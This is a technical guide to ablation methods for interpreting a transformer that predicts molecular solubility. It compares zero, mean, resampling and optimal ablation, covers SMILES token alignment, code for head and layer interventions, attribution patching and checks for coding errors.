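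Li and Janson introduced optimal ablation, which replaces a component's activity with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. It is meant to measure the best performance the model could have achieved without information from the component. They prove that no replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower average loss. Resampling amounts to trying many constants at random, and the average loss over those constants cannot be lower than the loss of the best one. Zero and the mean are constants themselves, so they cannot give a lower loss either.

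The guarantee holds only for the molecules used to find the constant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and improves the constant by gradient descent. It checks the loss on validation data every 50 steps and stops after 150 steps without improvement. The same precaution makes sense for ESOL. In the 12-head solubility model, each head's output has 64 numbers before the output matrix, so using one constant for all positions means fitting only 64 numbers to about 902 training compounds. Separate constants for the first 18 positions would need 1,152 numbers, more than the number of compounds. Li and Janson acknowledge that an optimal constant may bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task, which would make a component look less important than it is.

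### Four molecules

Suppose the intact model predicts the solubility of four compounds exactly, and one head adds 2.1, 1.9, 2.3 and 1.7 log units to the predictions for compounds 1 to 4. Suppose also that everything after the head is linear, so that any change in its contribution changes the prediction by the same amount. The group means are averages over compounds with the same ring system. Compounds 1 and 3 share one ring system, and compounds 2 and 4 share another.

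| Compound | Head adds | Error after zero ablation | Error after mean ablation | Error after group-mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | −2.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | −1.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 2.3 | −2.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 1.7 | −1.7 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| RMSE | | 2.01 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The mean contribution is 2.0 and its variance is 0.05. Zero ablation removes both, so the mean squared error is the sum of the squared mean and the variance:

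$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{zero}} = \mu^2 + \sigma^2 = 4.00 + 0.05 = 4.05$$

Almost 99% of the squared error comes from a constant offset shared by every compound. Adding a single number to the readout's output would correct it without any chemical information. A researcher who reported only the 2.01, and not the 0.22 that differs between compounds, could easily conclude that the head carries most of the model's information about solubility.

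With resampling, if the donor is drawn independently at random from the four compounds, the error is the difference between two contributions with the same variance. The expected squared error is therefore 2σ² = 0.10, and the root-mean-square error is 0.32. Excluding the compound itself from the draw raises the latter to 0.37. Resampling removes the same information as mean ablation, and the additional error comes from the donor's deviation from the mean, which is noise for the compound that receives it.

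In this example the optimal constant is the mean. Li and Janson show that this holds whenever the loss is squared error and the later computation is linear in the component's activity. The four numbers don't determine the result for an edited molecule. If replacing the hydroxyl group of compound 3 with fluorine lowered the head's contribution from 2.3 to 2.0, inserting the head's activity from the edited molecule would lower the prediction for compound 3 by 0.3. Mean ablation happens to lower it by the same amount, but only the edit links this change to the hydroxyl group.

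Some metrics do not show the difference between zero ablation and mean ablation. For every compound, the prediction after zero ablation is exactly 2.0 lower than after mean ablation, so both methods rank the compounds in the same order. If the task were to separate soluble from insoluble compounds, ROC-AUC would be identical for both. The mean signed error does show the difference, since it is −2.0 after zero ablation and zero after mean ablation.

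### Damage from unfamiliar activity

In real models, the computation after a head is nonlinear because of the feed-forward blocks and normalization steps. If zeroing a head removes a large constant, the residual stream shrinks and the next normalization step magnifies everything that remains, including contributions unrelated to the head.

Li and Janson divide the harm from ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information about the input, and "spoofing", which is the insertion of false information. Their illustration also applies to a model that predicts whether a compound enters the brain. If half of the compounds enter and the model relies entirely on one head, then without that head's information it can do no better than predict 50% for every compound, at a log loss of 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the head's activity from a compound of the opposite class, a fully confident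 model assigns probability 1 to the wrong answer and the loss is infinite. The inserted activity is normal for this head, so checking that it falls in the normal range would not reveal the problem.

Spoofing can also occur when the inserted value is one that no molecule produces. Suppose a head's output, *a*, is +1 for acids and −1 for bases, and the dataset has equal numbers of each. In the next block, one neuron responds to positive values and another to negative values, and together they add 1.5 × |*a*| to the predicted log solubility, so every compound receives 1.5. Replacing *a* with its mean, 0, silences both neurons and lowers every prediction by 1.5 log units, a factor of about 30 in solubility, although the model has lost no information that it was using.

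Zero ablation does the same damage here, while resampling does none, because +1 and −1 have the same effect. Either value is also an optimal constant, but gradient descent starting from the mean might not find it, because neural network software normally returns a gradient of zero there. Adding a small random shift to the starting point solves the problem.

Combining real activity from two inputs can still produce a state outside the model's normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case where all normal states lie within a circle of radius *r*. Taking the first coordinate from the point (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle, about 1.41*r* from its centre. Resampling one head while the other eleven keep their original activity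 mixes activity from two molecules in a similar way.

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the network's normal internal states harmless if it does not affect later computation and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that normal inputs leave inactive. This is a better criterion than whether the state is unusual because, as Li and Janson point out, the activities inside a network nearly determine one another, so changing almost any one of them produces a combination that would not otherwise occur.

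Distance from normal activity can be a misleading test of whether a replacement activation is realistic. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, flags an inserted activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the component's mean exceeds 2. This distance measures deviation relative to the normal spread in each direction. For a head with normally distributed activity in 64 dimensions, a typical activation lies about 8 from the mean, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every unmodified activation. The mean has a distance of zero and would always pass, even in the acid–base example, where inserting it silences both neurons.

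To test distance measures against a known truth, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the normal prompts in the benchmark, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions intended to switch the model's answer. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common distance measures were worse than chance at identifying the interventions that had succeeded through a hidden pathway (AUC 0.21 to 0.46). These interventions tended to lie closer to normal activity than the other successful ones.

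Liu and Chen got better results from a test further downstream. They recorded the range of each later neuron in normal runs, repeated the intervention with every later neuron held within its range, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This detected most of the hidden pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal. The same test would suit the solubility model. If ablating a head raises the RMSE by 0.12, but by only 0.03 when later neurons are held to their ranges on the training compounds, most of the increase depends on activity that no training compound produces.

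How often this happens seems to vary among ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task, where the researchers had optimized the intervention to succeed without using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These interventions were meant to produce a particular answer, whereas ablation is meant to remove a contribution, so the figures apply most directly to substituting activity from edited molecules and to restoration tests.

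### How far the methods agree

Li and Janson compared the methods on the 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks of GPT-2. They used the same task as Miller and colleagues, in which the model predicts who in a sentence receives something. To make the edited inputs, they changed only the names in each sentence. The effects below are average changes in the model's predictions, given as KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

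| Replacement | Average effect | Rank correlation with edited input |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Edited input | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal effect was 11.1% of the zero-ablation effect and 33.0% of the mean-ablation effect. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the effect in the older measurements, but they define spoofing broadly, as all damage beyond the optimal effect. The lost constant of 2.0 in the four-molecule example would therefore count, even though losing it gives the model no false information about the molecule. The ranking matters more in practice, because with a correlation of 0.590, a list of important heads made by zero ablation would differ substantially from one made with edited inputs.

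Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found smaller differences between constants in an earlier comparison, *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They proposed "peak ablation", which replaces each coordinate of a head's output with its most frequent value, and ablated random sets of coordinates in four transformers. RoBERTa, the one most like a SMILES encoder, predicted 73.0% of hidden tokens correctly when intact. With half of the coordinates ablated, it scored 52.6% with the peak value, 51.1% with the mean and 48.7% with zero. With resampling it scored between 16% and 25%, but the replacement activity came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. The equivalent in chemistry would be to take activity from strings that mostly do not describe a molecule.

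At 90% ablation, the order in RoBERTa reversed, with zero ablation at 11.2% and peak ablation at 6.4%, so peak ablation is not a safe default. Most coordinates had distributions centred on zero, which explains why zero and mean ablation often agree. Before choosing between those two, an experimenter can compare the size of a head's mean output with its spread across molecules. In the four-molecule example, this ratio is about 9, and the two methods disagree by the same factor.

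Several later studies report that zero and mean ablation agree closely for groups of components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which covers five language models and six tasks, accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for groups of heads and feed-forward blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for groups of neurons. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered arithmetic performance by 60.2% with zero ablation and 55.4% with mean ablation. The effects in both studies were often large, and methods that agree on large effects may still disagree on which single head matters.

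*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well ablating one head at a time identifies the known backup heads in GPT-2, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.603 when the head's activity was replaced with zero, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random values of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 with the mean. Where the code intervenes can matter even more than the replacement value. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.057) between the effects of zeroing before and after the matrix that mixes the heads.

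Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, reached a different verdict and chose zero ablation because it was more stable. Reward models resemble property predictors in that they read a sequence and return one number, in this case a score for an answer written by a language model. The researchers ablated the neurons with the highest average activity and measured how often the model still preferred the better of two answers:

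| | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy across 18 combinations of model and training goal | 48.4% to 68.0% | 6.7% to 79.4% |
| Reported variance | 0.06 to 4.63 | 3.27 to 42.69 |

Zero ablation gave more consistent results, but that does not make it the better measure of lost information. A model with no information about the answers would be right about half the time. A model that is right in only 6.7% of cases still distinguishes good answers from bad ones but ranks them in reverse, so mean ablation must have done something other than delete information. Zero ablation avoids such reversals here, but it could be stable because it always does the same large damage. This is more likely because the researchers selected neurons with high average activity, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation keeps.

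All of these comparisons used language or vision models, and they give no reason to expect one method to work best in chemistry. Mean ablation is a reasonable first choice for a solubility predictor, with resampling from real molecules as a check. If mean ablation does much more damage than resampling, as in the acid–base example, the mean is probably unlike the values the head normally produces. Zero ablation is worth adding when the question includes the head's constant contribution.

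### Which molecules to average over

When a head's output is replaced with its mean, the choice of compounds to average over determines what information is removed. The mean over all training compounds removes everything in the head's output that distinguishes one molecule from another. But this mean may be unsuitable if the test compounds are chemically different from the training compounds. For example, a mean over small, flexible solvents could be far from anything the head produces for large, fused ring systems, and some of the drop in performance would then come from the mismatch rather than from the loss of information.

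Averaging activity over compounds with the same scaffold (the ring systems and the links between them, without side chains) avoids much of that mismatch. It suits tests of whether a head tracks substituents. However, a dataset as small as ESOL has few compounds for many scaffolds, and compounds without rings have no scaffold in this sense. If a test compound is the only member of its group and the experimenter includes it in the average, the replacement equals the original activity and the ablation effect is necessarily zero. In a group of two, including the test compound halves the change in activity. The experimenter should compute the averages from training compounds alone and report how many test compounds have a large enough group.

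Averaging a head's activity over strings of the same length ensures that every position exists in every reference molecule. However, length is related to solubility, so the ablated head may still pass on information about length that helps the model predict solubility.

Matched molecular pairs are the narrowest reference set. The two compounds in a pair differ by one small change at one site, such as acetaminophen and its fluorine analogue. These pairs give the most chemically specific results but the least general, because the effect of a group may depend on where it sits. A claim about hydroxyl groups therefore needs many pairs with different scaffolds. Running the substitution in both directions also helps, because adding a group and removing it may not have equal effects in a nonlinear model.

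### Strings of different lengths

A head produces a vector at every token, so the experimenter needs a replacement for each position. Positions in SMILES strings do not correspond across molecules. Position 7 is the nitrogen in `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1` but an opening parenthesis in `Oc1ccc(NC(C)=O)cc1`, which is the same molecule. An average over position 7 of all the training compounds therefore mixes atoms, brackets and ring digits.

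Means taken at each position also cause a problem when inputs differ in length. Li and Janson noticed that only the longest input reaches the last position, so the "mean" there is that input's own activity, which identifies the input. They used a separate mean for each position up to the length of the shortest input and one pooled mean for all later positions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* instead averages at each position over all inputs long enough to reach it, and uses an overall mean beyond the longest input. These rules suit sentences built from a template, but molecule strings can be very short. If the shortest in a set is ethanol, `CCO`, with three tokens, Li and Janson's rule would use the same pooled mean at nearly every position.

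A simpler option is to ignore position. *Conditional Co-Ablation* pools the activity from all token positions and uses either the pool's mean or, for resampling, single vectors drawn from the pool as the replacement. For SMILES, an experimenter could also average by token type, so that a closing parenthesis receives the mean over closing parentheses and an aromatic carbon the mean over aromatic carbons. This keeps the replacement closer to what later layers normally receive at that token type. It also leaves the token's identity in the head's output, so the test measures only what the head adds beyond that identity.

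Resampling whole strings requires a rule for donors whose length differs from the original string's. Li and Janson used the first part of a longer donor and added padding tokens in front of a shorter one. In GPT-2, which reads from left to right, the activity at the first ten positions depends only on those ten tokens. A SMILES encoder reads the whole string at once, so the activity at those positions also depends on the part of the donor that the experimenter cuts off. Drawing donors of equal length avoids cutting and padding, but the ablation then leaves information about length in place.

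The tokens of an edited molecule can be properly aligned with those of the original. Replacing the hydroxyl group of acetaminophen with fluorine changes one token and leaves the others in place. Turning the hydroxyl into a methoxy group, `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(OC)cc1`, adds a carbon at position 15, so the old positions 15 to 18 correspond to the new positions 16 to 19. Removing the group, `CC(=O)Nc1ccccc1`, deletes three tokens, so the original hydroxyl oxygen and its two parentheses have no counterpart. The experimenter then has to replace the activity at those three positions with something else, such as the token-type mean, or leave it unchanged.

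An edit to a molecule can also change the order of the atoms in its canonical string. The experimenter can still match atoms by their place in the molecule, but each atom's neighbours in the text will differ. Writing the atoms of both molecules in the same order fixes that but may give the model a non-canonical string, which is unfamiliar if the model trained only on canonical ones.

Some experiments can avoid alignment by intervening at a position that all inputs share. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) studied a transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles. A special marker follows the clues in every puzzle, and they replaced a head's output at that marker with its mean over 1,280 held-out puzzles. For each of three heads, this raised the scores of illegal moves in the head's own region of the board by 0.94 to 1.69 and slightly lowered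 them in a comparison region.

Many SMILES encoders place a special token before the first atom, which gives all molecules a shared position where a head's output can be replaced. MAT's dummy atom could serve the same purpose. Replacing the output only at that position would test only the head's contribution there. If the model averages over all positions before the readout, the head can still affect the prediction through every other token, so finding no effect would not show that the model can do without the head.

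## How to ablate heads, layers and neurons

An ablation takes only a few lines of code that overwrite one array while the model runs. It is harder to overwrite the right array and keep everything else identical between the intact and ablated runs.

### The procedure in order

```
fix the weights, the test compounds and their SMILES strings
switch off dropout and every other source of randomness

for each test compound i:
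    baseline[i] = model(x[i])

for each component c:
    r[c] = mean activity of c over the training compounds, without padding

for each component c:
    overwrite the activity of c with r[c] during the forward pass
    for each test compound i:
        ablated[c, i] = model(x[i])
    remove the intervention
    effect[c] = RMSE(ablated[c], y) - RMSE(baseline, y)
```

The pseudocode uses mean ablation; other replacement values change only the line that computes `r[c]`.

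The input strings should follow the conventions of the model's pretraining. IBM's *MoLFormer-XL-both-10%*, the page for MoLFormer's public weights, reports that stereochemistry was removed from the training strings and that non-canonical strings may give worse results. The public weights were trained on only 10% of the data. The public version's error on ESOL is 0.3295, compared with 0.2787 for the full model, so ablating it tests a somewhat weaker predictor than the one in the paper.

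Dropout sets a random share of activations to zero during training. If it stays on during an ablation experiment, it adds random ablations to every run. In PyTorch, `model.eval()` switches dropout off. `torch.no_grad()` only stops gradients from being recorded and doesn't change whether dropout is on.

Saving each molecule's prediction for every ablated head takes little storage, since the table for 144 heads and 113 compounds has only 16,272 entries. A researcher can later use the table to compute a different error measure, or sort the changes in prediction by functional group, without running the model again.

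### Attention heads

Each of the 12 heads in a layer of the solubility model produces 64 numbers per token. The model places these side by side in a vector of 768 numbers and then multiplies by the output matrix. The place to intervene is just before that multiplication, where head *h* (counting from 0) occupies its own block of 64 coordinates:

```
def replace_head(module, inputs):        # runs just before the output matrix
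    z = inputs[0].clone()                # molecules × tokens × 768
    z[:, :, 64*h : 64*(h+1)] = r         # r holds 64 numbers
    return (z,)
```

After the multiplication, every coordinate mixes all 12 heads, so overwriting the same 64 coordinates there would slightly damage every head without removing any of them. This probably explains the near-zero correlation between the two placements in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*.

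*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) multiplies each head's output by a switch, which is set to 0 to remove the head. IBM's published code for MoLFormer, *modeling molformer*, includes such a switch, called `head_mask`. Because `head_mask` multiplies the head's output, it can perform zero ablation but not mean ablation, which needs an intervention like the one above.

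Masking attention scores before the softmax is a different experiment. It stops a head from reading certain tokens, but the softmax then makes the remaining weights sum to one again. If *B* is the set of blocked tokens, the weight on any other token *k* becomes

$$\alpha_k' = \frac{\alpha_k}{1 - \sum_{j \in B} \alpha_j}$$

as *WISH* (2026), a paper on models that combine images and text, derives. Suppose that a head at position 17 of acetaminophen gives a weight of 0.60 to position 8, 0.25 to its own position and 0.15 to position 7. Blocking position 8 raises the other two weights to 0.625 and 0.375. The head still writes a full-strength output, now built from tokens that it normally gives little weight. Any change in the prediction therefore mixes the loss of position 8 with the amplification of the rest. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax removes the contribution of position 8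 and leaves the others as they were.

The amplification could be severe in a chemistry model. The *Supplementary Information* to the MoLFormer paper shows attention maps for two molecules, and from the ninth layer upward most of the attention goes to closing parentheses. If a head gave them 80% of its attention, blocking them would multiply its other attention weights by five.

### Linear attention in MoLFormer

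MoLFormer has no softmax. Ross and colleagues compute the output of a head at position *m* as

$$o_m = \frac{\sum_n \big\langle \varphi(R_m q_m),\, \varphi(R_n k_n)\big\rangle\, v_n}{\sum_n \big\langle \varphi(R_m q_m),\, \varphi(R_n k_n)\big\rangle}$$

where *R*<sub>m</sub> rotates a vector by an amount that depends on its position. In the public version, φ multiplies the 64 numbers of a query or key by a random matrix and sets negative results to zero, leaving 32 numbers. The code first sums the products of φ(*k*) and *v* over all tokens, and every query then uses the same sum. It never computes the individual attention weights, which is why the method is fast on long strings.

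Ablating a whole head works as before, because the head still outputs 64 numbers per token. Blocking single tokens works differently, since there are no scores to mask. An experimenter can set φ(*k*) to zero for the blocked token, which removes it from both the numerator and the denominator and so increases the other tokens' weights, as a softmax would. Setting the token's value vector *v* to zero instead leaves the denominator unchanged, which avoids this increase. Both methods block the token for every position that attends to it. To stop only position 17 from attending to position 8, the experimenter needs the full table of attention weights, which IBM's code builds only when the user requests attention maps.

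By default, the code draws a new random matrix on every forward pass, even with dropout off. Two runs of the intact model therefore give different predictions, and the difference could be mistaken for an ablation effect. The `deterministic_eval` setting prevents this. It is off by default in IBM's *MoLFormer-XL-both-10pct / configuration_molformer.py* (2023), although the example on the model's web page turns it on. Fine-tuning draws a new matrix on every pass regardless of the setting, so the last matrix is only one of many the model was tuned with. The experiment is therefore worth repeating with several matrices, each time using the same one for the intact and ablated runs.

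### Layers and their two halves

To test layer 5 itself, the experimenter has to replace only what that layer adds to the residual stream. In most software, a layer's output is the whole stream after that layer, including everything the earlier layers added. Overwriting this output with a constant at every token erases all information about the molecule, so the model predicts the same solubility for all 113 compounds. This would happen at any layer, so the result is not evidence about what layer 5 does.

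Skipping the layer, so that the stream passes from layer 4 to layer 6 unchanged, is the zero-ablation version of this test. Whether it is the same as setting the layer's contributions to zero depends on where the model normalizes the stream:

$$\text{before the block:}\;\; x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)) \qquad\quad \text{after the block:}\;\; x \leftarrow \mathrm{LN}(x + \mathrm{Attn}(x))$$

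If a model normalizes before each block, setting a block's output to zero is the same as skipping the block, because both leave the residual stream *x* unchanged. MoLFormer normalizes after the block, so setting its attention output to zero still leaves LN(*x*), which rescales and shifts the stream with learned parameters. Skipping the block and its normalization avoids this step. A report should state which method the researcher used.

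An experimenter can also ablate the attention and feed-forward halves of a layer separately. Testing each half alone and both together takes three ablations per layer. The effects of ablating each half may not add up to the effect of ablating both, because the feed-forward half's input includes the attention half's output.

If the experimenter sets all 12 heads to zero before the output matrix, MoLFormer still adds that matrix's bias, a constant vector that does not depend on the heads. Removing the attention half would remove this bias too.

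Michel and colleagues removed all but one head in a layer, an intermediate step between ablating a single head and ablating the whole layer. In BERT, keeping only the best head in any one layer lowered accuracy by at most 0.96 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

Model compression studies also remove layers, but they usually retrain the model afterward. Rahman (2025), in *Strategic Fusion Optimizes Transformer Compression*, removed layers from BERT and retrained the remaining model with the original as a teacher. The smaller models beat the original on six of nine datasets. Like the retrained versions of MAT, they are not ablations of the original model.

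### Neurons and autoencoder features

A neuron's activation is a single number per token. The feed-forward block multiplies this number by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. To ablate the neuron, the experimenter overwrites the number after the nonlinear function and before the block's second weight matrix.

Ablation results are hard to interpret. Kadem and Zheng list polysemanticity, in which one unit serves several unrelated concepts, among the main problems of ablation studies. Suppose a neuron responds to both nitro groups and bromine atoms. Ablating it worsens predictions for both kinds of compound, and averaging the two effects hides the size of each. A model can also spread one concept over many neurons, so that removing any one of them does almost nothing.

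Ablating a group of neurons together helps with the second problem. The researcher should choose the group using training or validation compounds, because a group chosen for its effect on the test compounds will look more important than it is.

For the first problem, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the model's activity *x* from a few active features:

$$x = \underbrace{b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i}_{\text{reconstruction } \hat{x}} + \;\varepsilon$$

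Each feature has a fixed direction *d*<sub>i</sub> and a strength *f*<sub>i</sub> that is zero for most inputs. Ideally, one feature responds to nitro groups and another to bromine. Zero is a sensible replacement value here because a feature's strength is normally zero when its concept is absent. The reconstruction error ε is the part of the activity that the autoencoder does not capture.

The simplest code replaces *x* with the reconstruction minus one feature, which also deletes ε. Suppose the solubility model has an RMSE of 0.60, which rises to 0.68 when the full reconstruction replaces *x*, and to 0.70 when one feature is missing as well. The feature would seem to account for an increase of 0.10, but 0.08 of that comes from the autoencoder's own error. The better method keeps ε at its original value for each molecule and changes only the feature:

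$$x' = x + (r_i - f_i)\, d_i$$

Even then, ε may contain part of the concept, so the model could be using nitro groups despite a small effect. The run with the full reconstruction is still useful because the rise from 0.60 to 0.68 shows how much of the information the model uses is missing from the features.

### What the runs cost

| Components ablated | Number of ablations | Molecule evaluations (113 compounds) |
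|---|---|---|
| Attention half, feed-forward half and both, in 12 layers | 36 | 4,068 |
| Single heads | 144 | 16,272 |
| Pairs of heads | 10,296 | 1,163,448 |
| Single neurons, with 3,072 per layer | 36,864 | 4,165,632 |
| Triples of heads | 487,344 | 55,069,872 |

The baseline adds 113 evaluations, and computing the means takes one pass over the roughly 902 training compounds. If a graphics card processes 1,000 molecules per second, ablating the heads one at a time takes 16 seconds, in pairs 19 minutes and in triples about 15 hours. Resampling with 20 donors per molecule multiplies each of these times by 20.

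An ablation in layer 9 doesn't change the outputs of layers 1 to 8, so the experimenter can save the residual stream from the baseline run and start each ablated run at layer 9. Ablating all 144 heads one at a time this way takes 46% fewer layer computations.

### A gradient approximation

Large language models have far more components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activities in one such model for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, which is too many to ablate one by one. They study an approximation called attribution patching. It multiplies the change in activity by the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss responds to a very small change:

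$$\hat{\Delta}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\big(r - a_t(x_i)\big)^{\!\top}\, \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial a_t(x_i)}$$

The inner sum runs over the tokens *t* of molecule *i*. Estimating the effects of all components takes one forward and one backward pass, plus a second forward pass if the replacement comes from another molecule. When the replacement is zero, the absolute value of this product is the importance score Michel and colleagues used to rank heads. Taking absolute values stops opposite effects on different molecules from canceling, but it also hides whether an ablation helps or harms. In their translation model, removing a single head significantly changed the translation score for 8 of 96 encoder heads, and half of those removals improved it.

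With squared error, the approximation has a flaw that matters for solubility. The gradient of the loss is proportional to the intact model's error, so it is zero for any compound that the model predicts exactly, even if the ablation would change the prediction a lot. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) describe the same failure for KL divergence, whose gradient is zero at the intact model, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. In the earlier formula for the change in mean squared error, the approximation keeps the *d* × *e* term and drops the *d*² term. For the four invented compounds whose terms were 0.38 and −0.38, it would give an improvement of 0.38 when the true change is zero. The remedy is to take the gradient of the prediction instead of the loss, use it to estimate each *d*<sub>i</sub>, and put the estimates into the full formula.

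Curvature also causes errors, because a gradient describes only small changes and an ablation can be large. In the earlier acid–base example, the model adds 1.5 × |*a*| to the prediction, with *a* = +1 for acids and −1 for bases. If an acid receives the activity of a base, the prediction doesn't change, but the approximation gives (−1 − 1) × 1.5 = −3.0 log units. *SAGE* (2024) describes a standard remedy, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the original and the replacement activity. In this example, the slopes of +1.5 and −1.5 cancel, giving the correct estimate of zero.

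Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which the approximation misses important components. The first is saturated attention, where a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, so a small change in a query or key has no effect, although a large change would. The second is cancellation between a head's direct and indirect effects. If a head raises a prediction by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, its true effect is 0.05. Overstating the indirect effect by 5% reduces the estimate to 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) adds that the softmax can hide influential attention scores, because it shifts weight to other tokens and the gradient vanishes.

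How large the errors are in practice depends on the task. Syed and colleagues compared estimated and true effects for connections in a small language model and found a weak relationship (*R*² = 0.27). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the layers after the component. They correct for it with second derivatives, either in one step or in five smaller ones. The errors below are averages over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

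| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, who receives something | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, who receives something | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, who receives something | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by its true effect but only 27th by its first-order gradient estimate. A second-order correction that is large relative to the first-order estimate can flag such cases. Zhang and Wang suggest a threshold of 0.3 for this ratio, which was 1.32 for this head. In Pythia-410M, the threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much.

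Ablating each of the 144 heads in a small chemistry model takes seconds and gives the exact answer, so there is no reason to accept these errors. The approximation makes more sense for neurons and autoencoder features. For neurons, it works better after the nonlinear function, where the response was already close to linear and Zhang and Wang's correction therefore changed little. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates only to decide what to ablate first, then measuring the top candidates with real interventions. They also ablate random groups of the remaining components to check how large an effect the estimates could have missed.

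### Checks that catch coding errors

A faulty ablation usually runs without an error message and returns believable numbers. A few tests with known answers catch most of the faults:

| Test | Correct result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a component with its own activity | Exactly the baseline predictions | Randomness left on, or activity inserted in a different place from where it was saved |
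| Overwrite it with a large random vector | Different predictions | An intervention that never takes effect |
| Compare the layers before the intervention | No change | The wrong layer |
| Run a molecule alone and in a batch with longer ones | The same prediction, up to rounding | Padding that affects the result |
| Rerun the baseline after the last ablation | Exactly the baseline predictions | An intervention left in place |
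| Overwrite the final vector at every token with one constant | The same prediction for every molecule | Information that bypasses the intervention |

The exact comparisons need the same batches and settings in both runs, since a different order of arithmetic can change the last digits.

Padding consists of filler tokens that make all strings in a batch equally long. If ethanol, `CCO`, shares a batch with a 45-token molecule, 42 of ethanol's 45 positions are padding. IBM's code stops other tokens from attending to the padding and leaves it out of the pooled vector, but it still computes a head output at every padding position. A plain average over the saved array would include these outputs, so the experimenter has to exclude them when computing the replacement value.

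The last test in the table gives a constant prediction only because it overwrites everything that reaches the readout. Ablating all heads and feed-forward blocks is not enough to make the prediction constant, because the tokens' starting vectors still reach the readout through the residual stream. A constant prediction has an RMSE at least as large as the standard deviation of the measured solubilities.

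Replacing all 144 heads with constants is another good test. No information then moves between tokens, and MoLFormer uses position only inside its attention heads, so the prediction can depend only on which tokens the string contains and how many of each. Hydroquinone, `Oc1ccc(O)cc1`, and resorcinol, `Oc1cccc(O)c1`, contain the same 12 tokens in a different order. If the model predicts different solubilities for them, some head is still active.

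Researchers should repeat the tests after every software update. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reports that an update to a widely used library caused silent bugs in many experiments by changing what the layers of two model families return, from a tuple (a list whose first item is the activity) to the activity itself. Code that takes the first item would now get the activity of the first molecule in the batch, and could ablate the layer for that molecule only. Dumas's library automatically checks array shapes and whether interventions change the output. However, it was built for language models that read from left to right, so users of SMILES encoders may have to write such checks themselves.

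Code that passes all these tests can be checked further on a model whose workings are known. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides a set of small transformers trained to carry out specified circuits and to keep all other components from affecting the output. Correct ablation code should measure large effects inside the circuit and almost none outside it.

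## Comparison components and the role of chance

In an earlier example, ablating head 3 in layer 5 of the solubility model raised the RMSE from 0.60 to 0.72. The later layers were trained with the output of every head, so replacing any head's output might raise the error somewhat. The effect of head 3 is unusual only if ablating a typical head in layer 5 raises the RMSE by much less than 0.12, for example by 0.01 rather than 0.10.

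A matched control is a component, or group of components, of the same kind, number and depth as those being tested, with a similar activation size where possible. The experimenter ablates it in the same way on the same molecules. This separates the effect of ablating the tested components from the effect of disturbing the network at all. It does not show that the tested components are specific to solubility. Showing that requires measuring how their ablation affects predictions of other properties.

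### Matching by kind, number, layer and size

Heads and neurons have different functions, so neither is a good control for the other. The number of components ablated matters because damage usually grows with it, though not always in proportion. Layer matters regardless of any role in chemistry, because a change in layer 2 passes through ten more layers, which may amplify it or compensate for it, while a change in layer 12 goes almost straight into the pooled vector.

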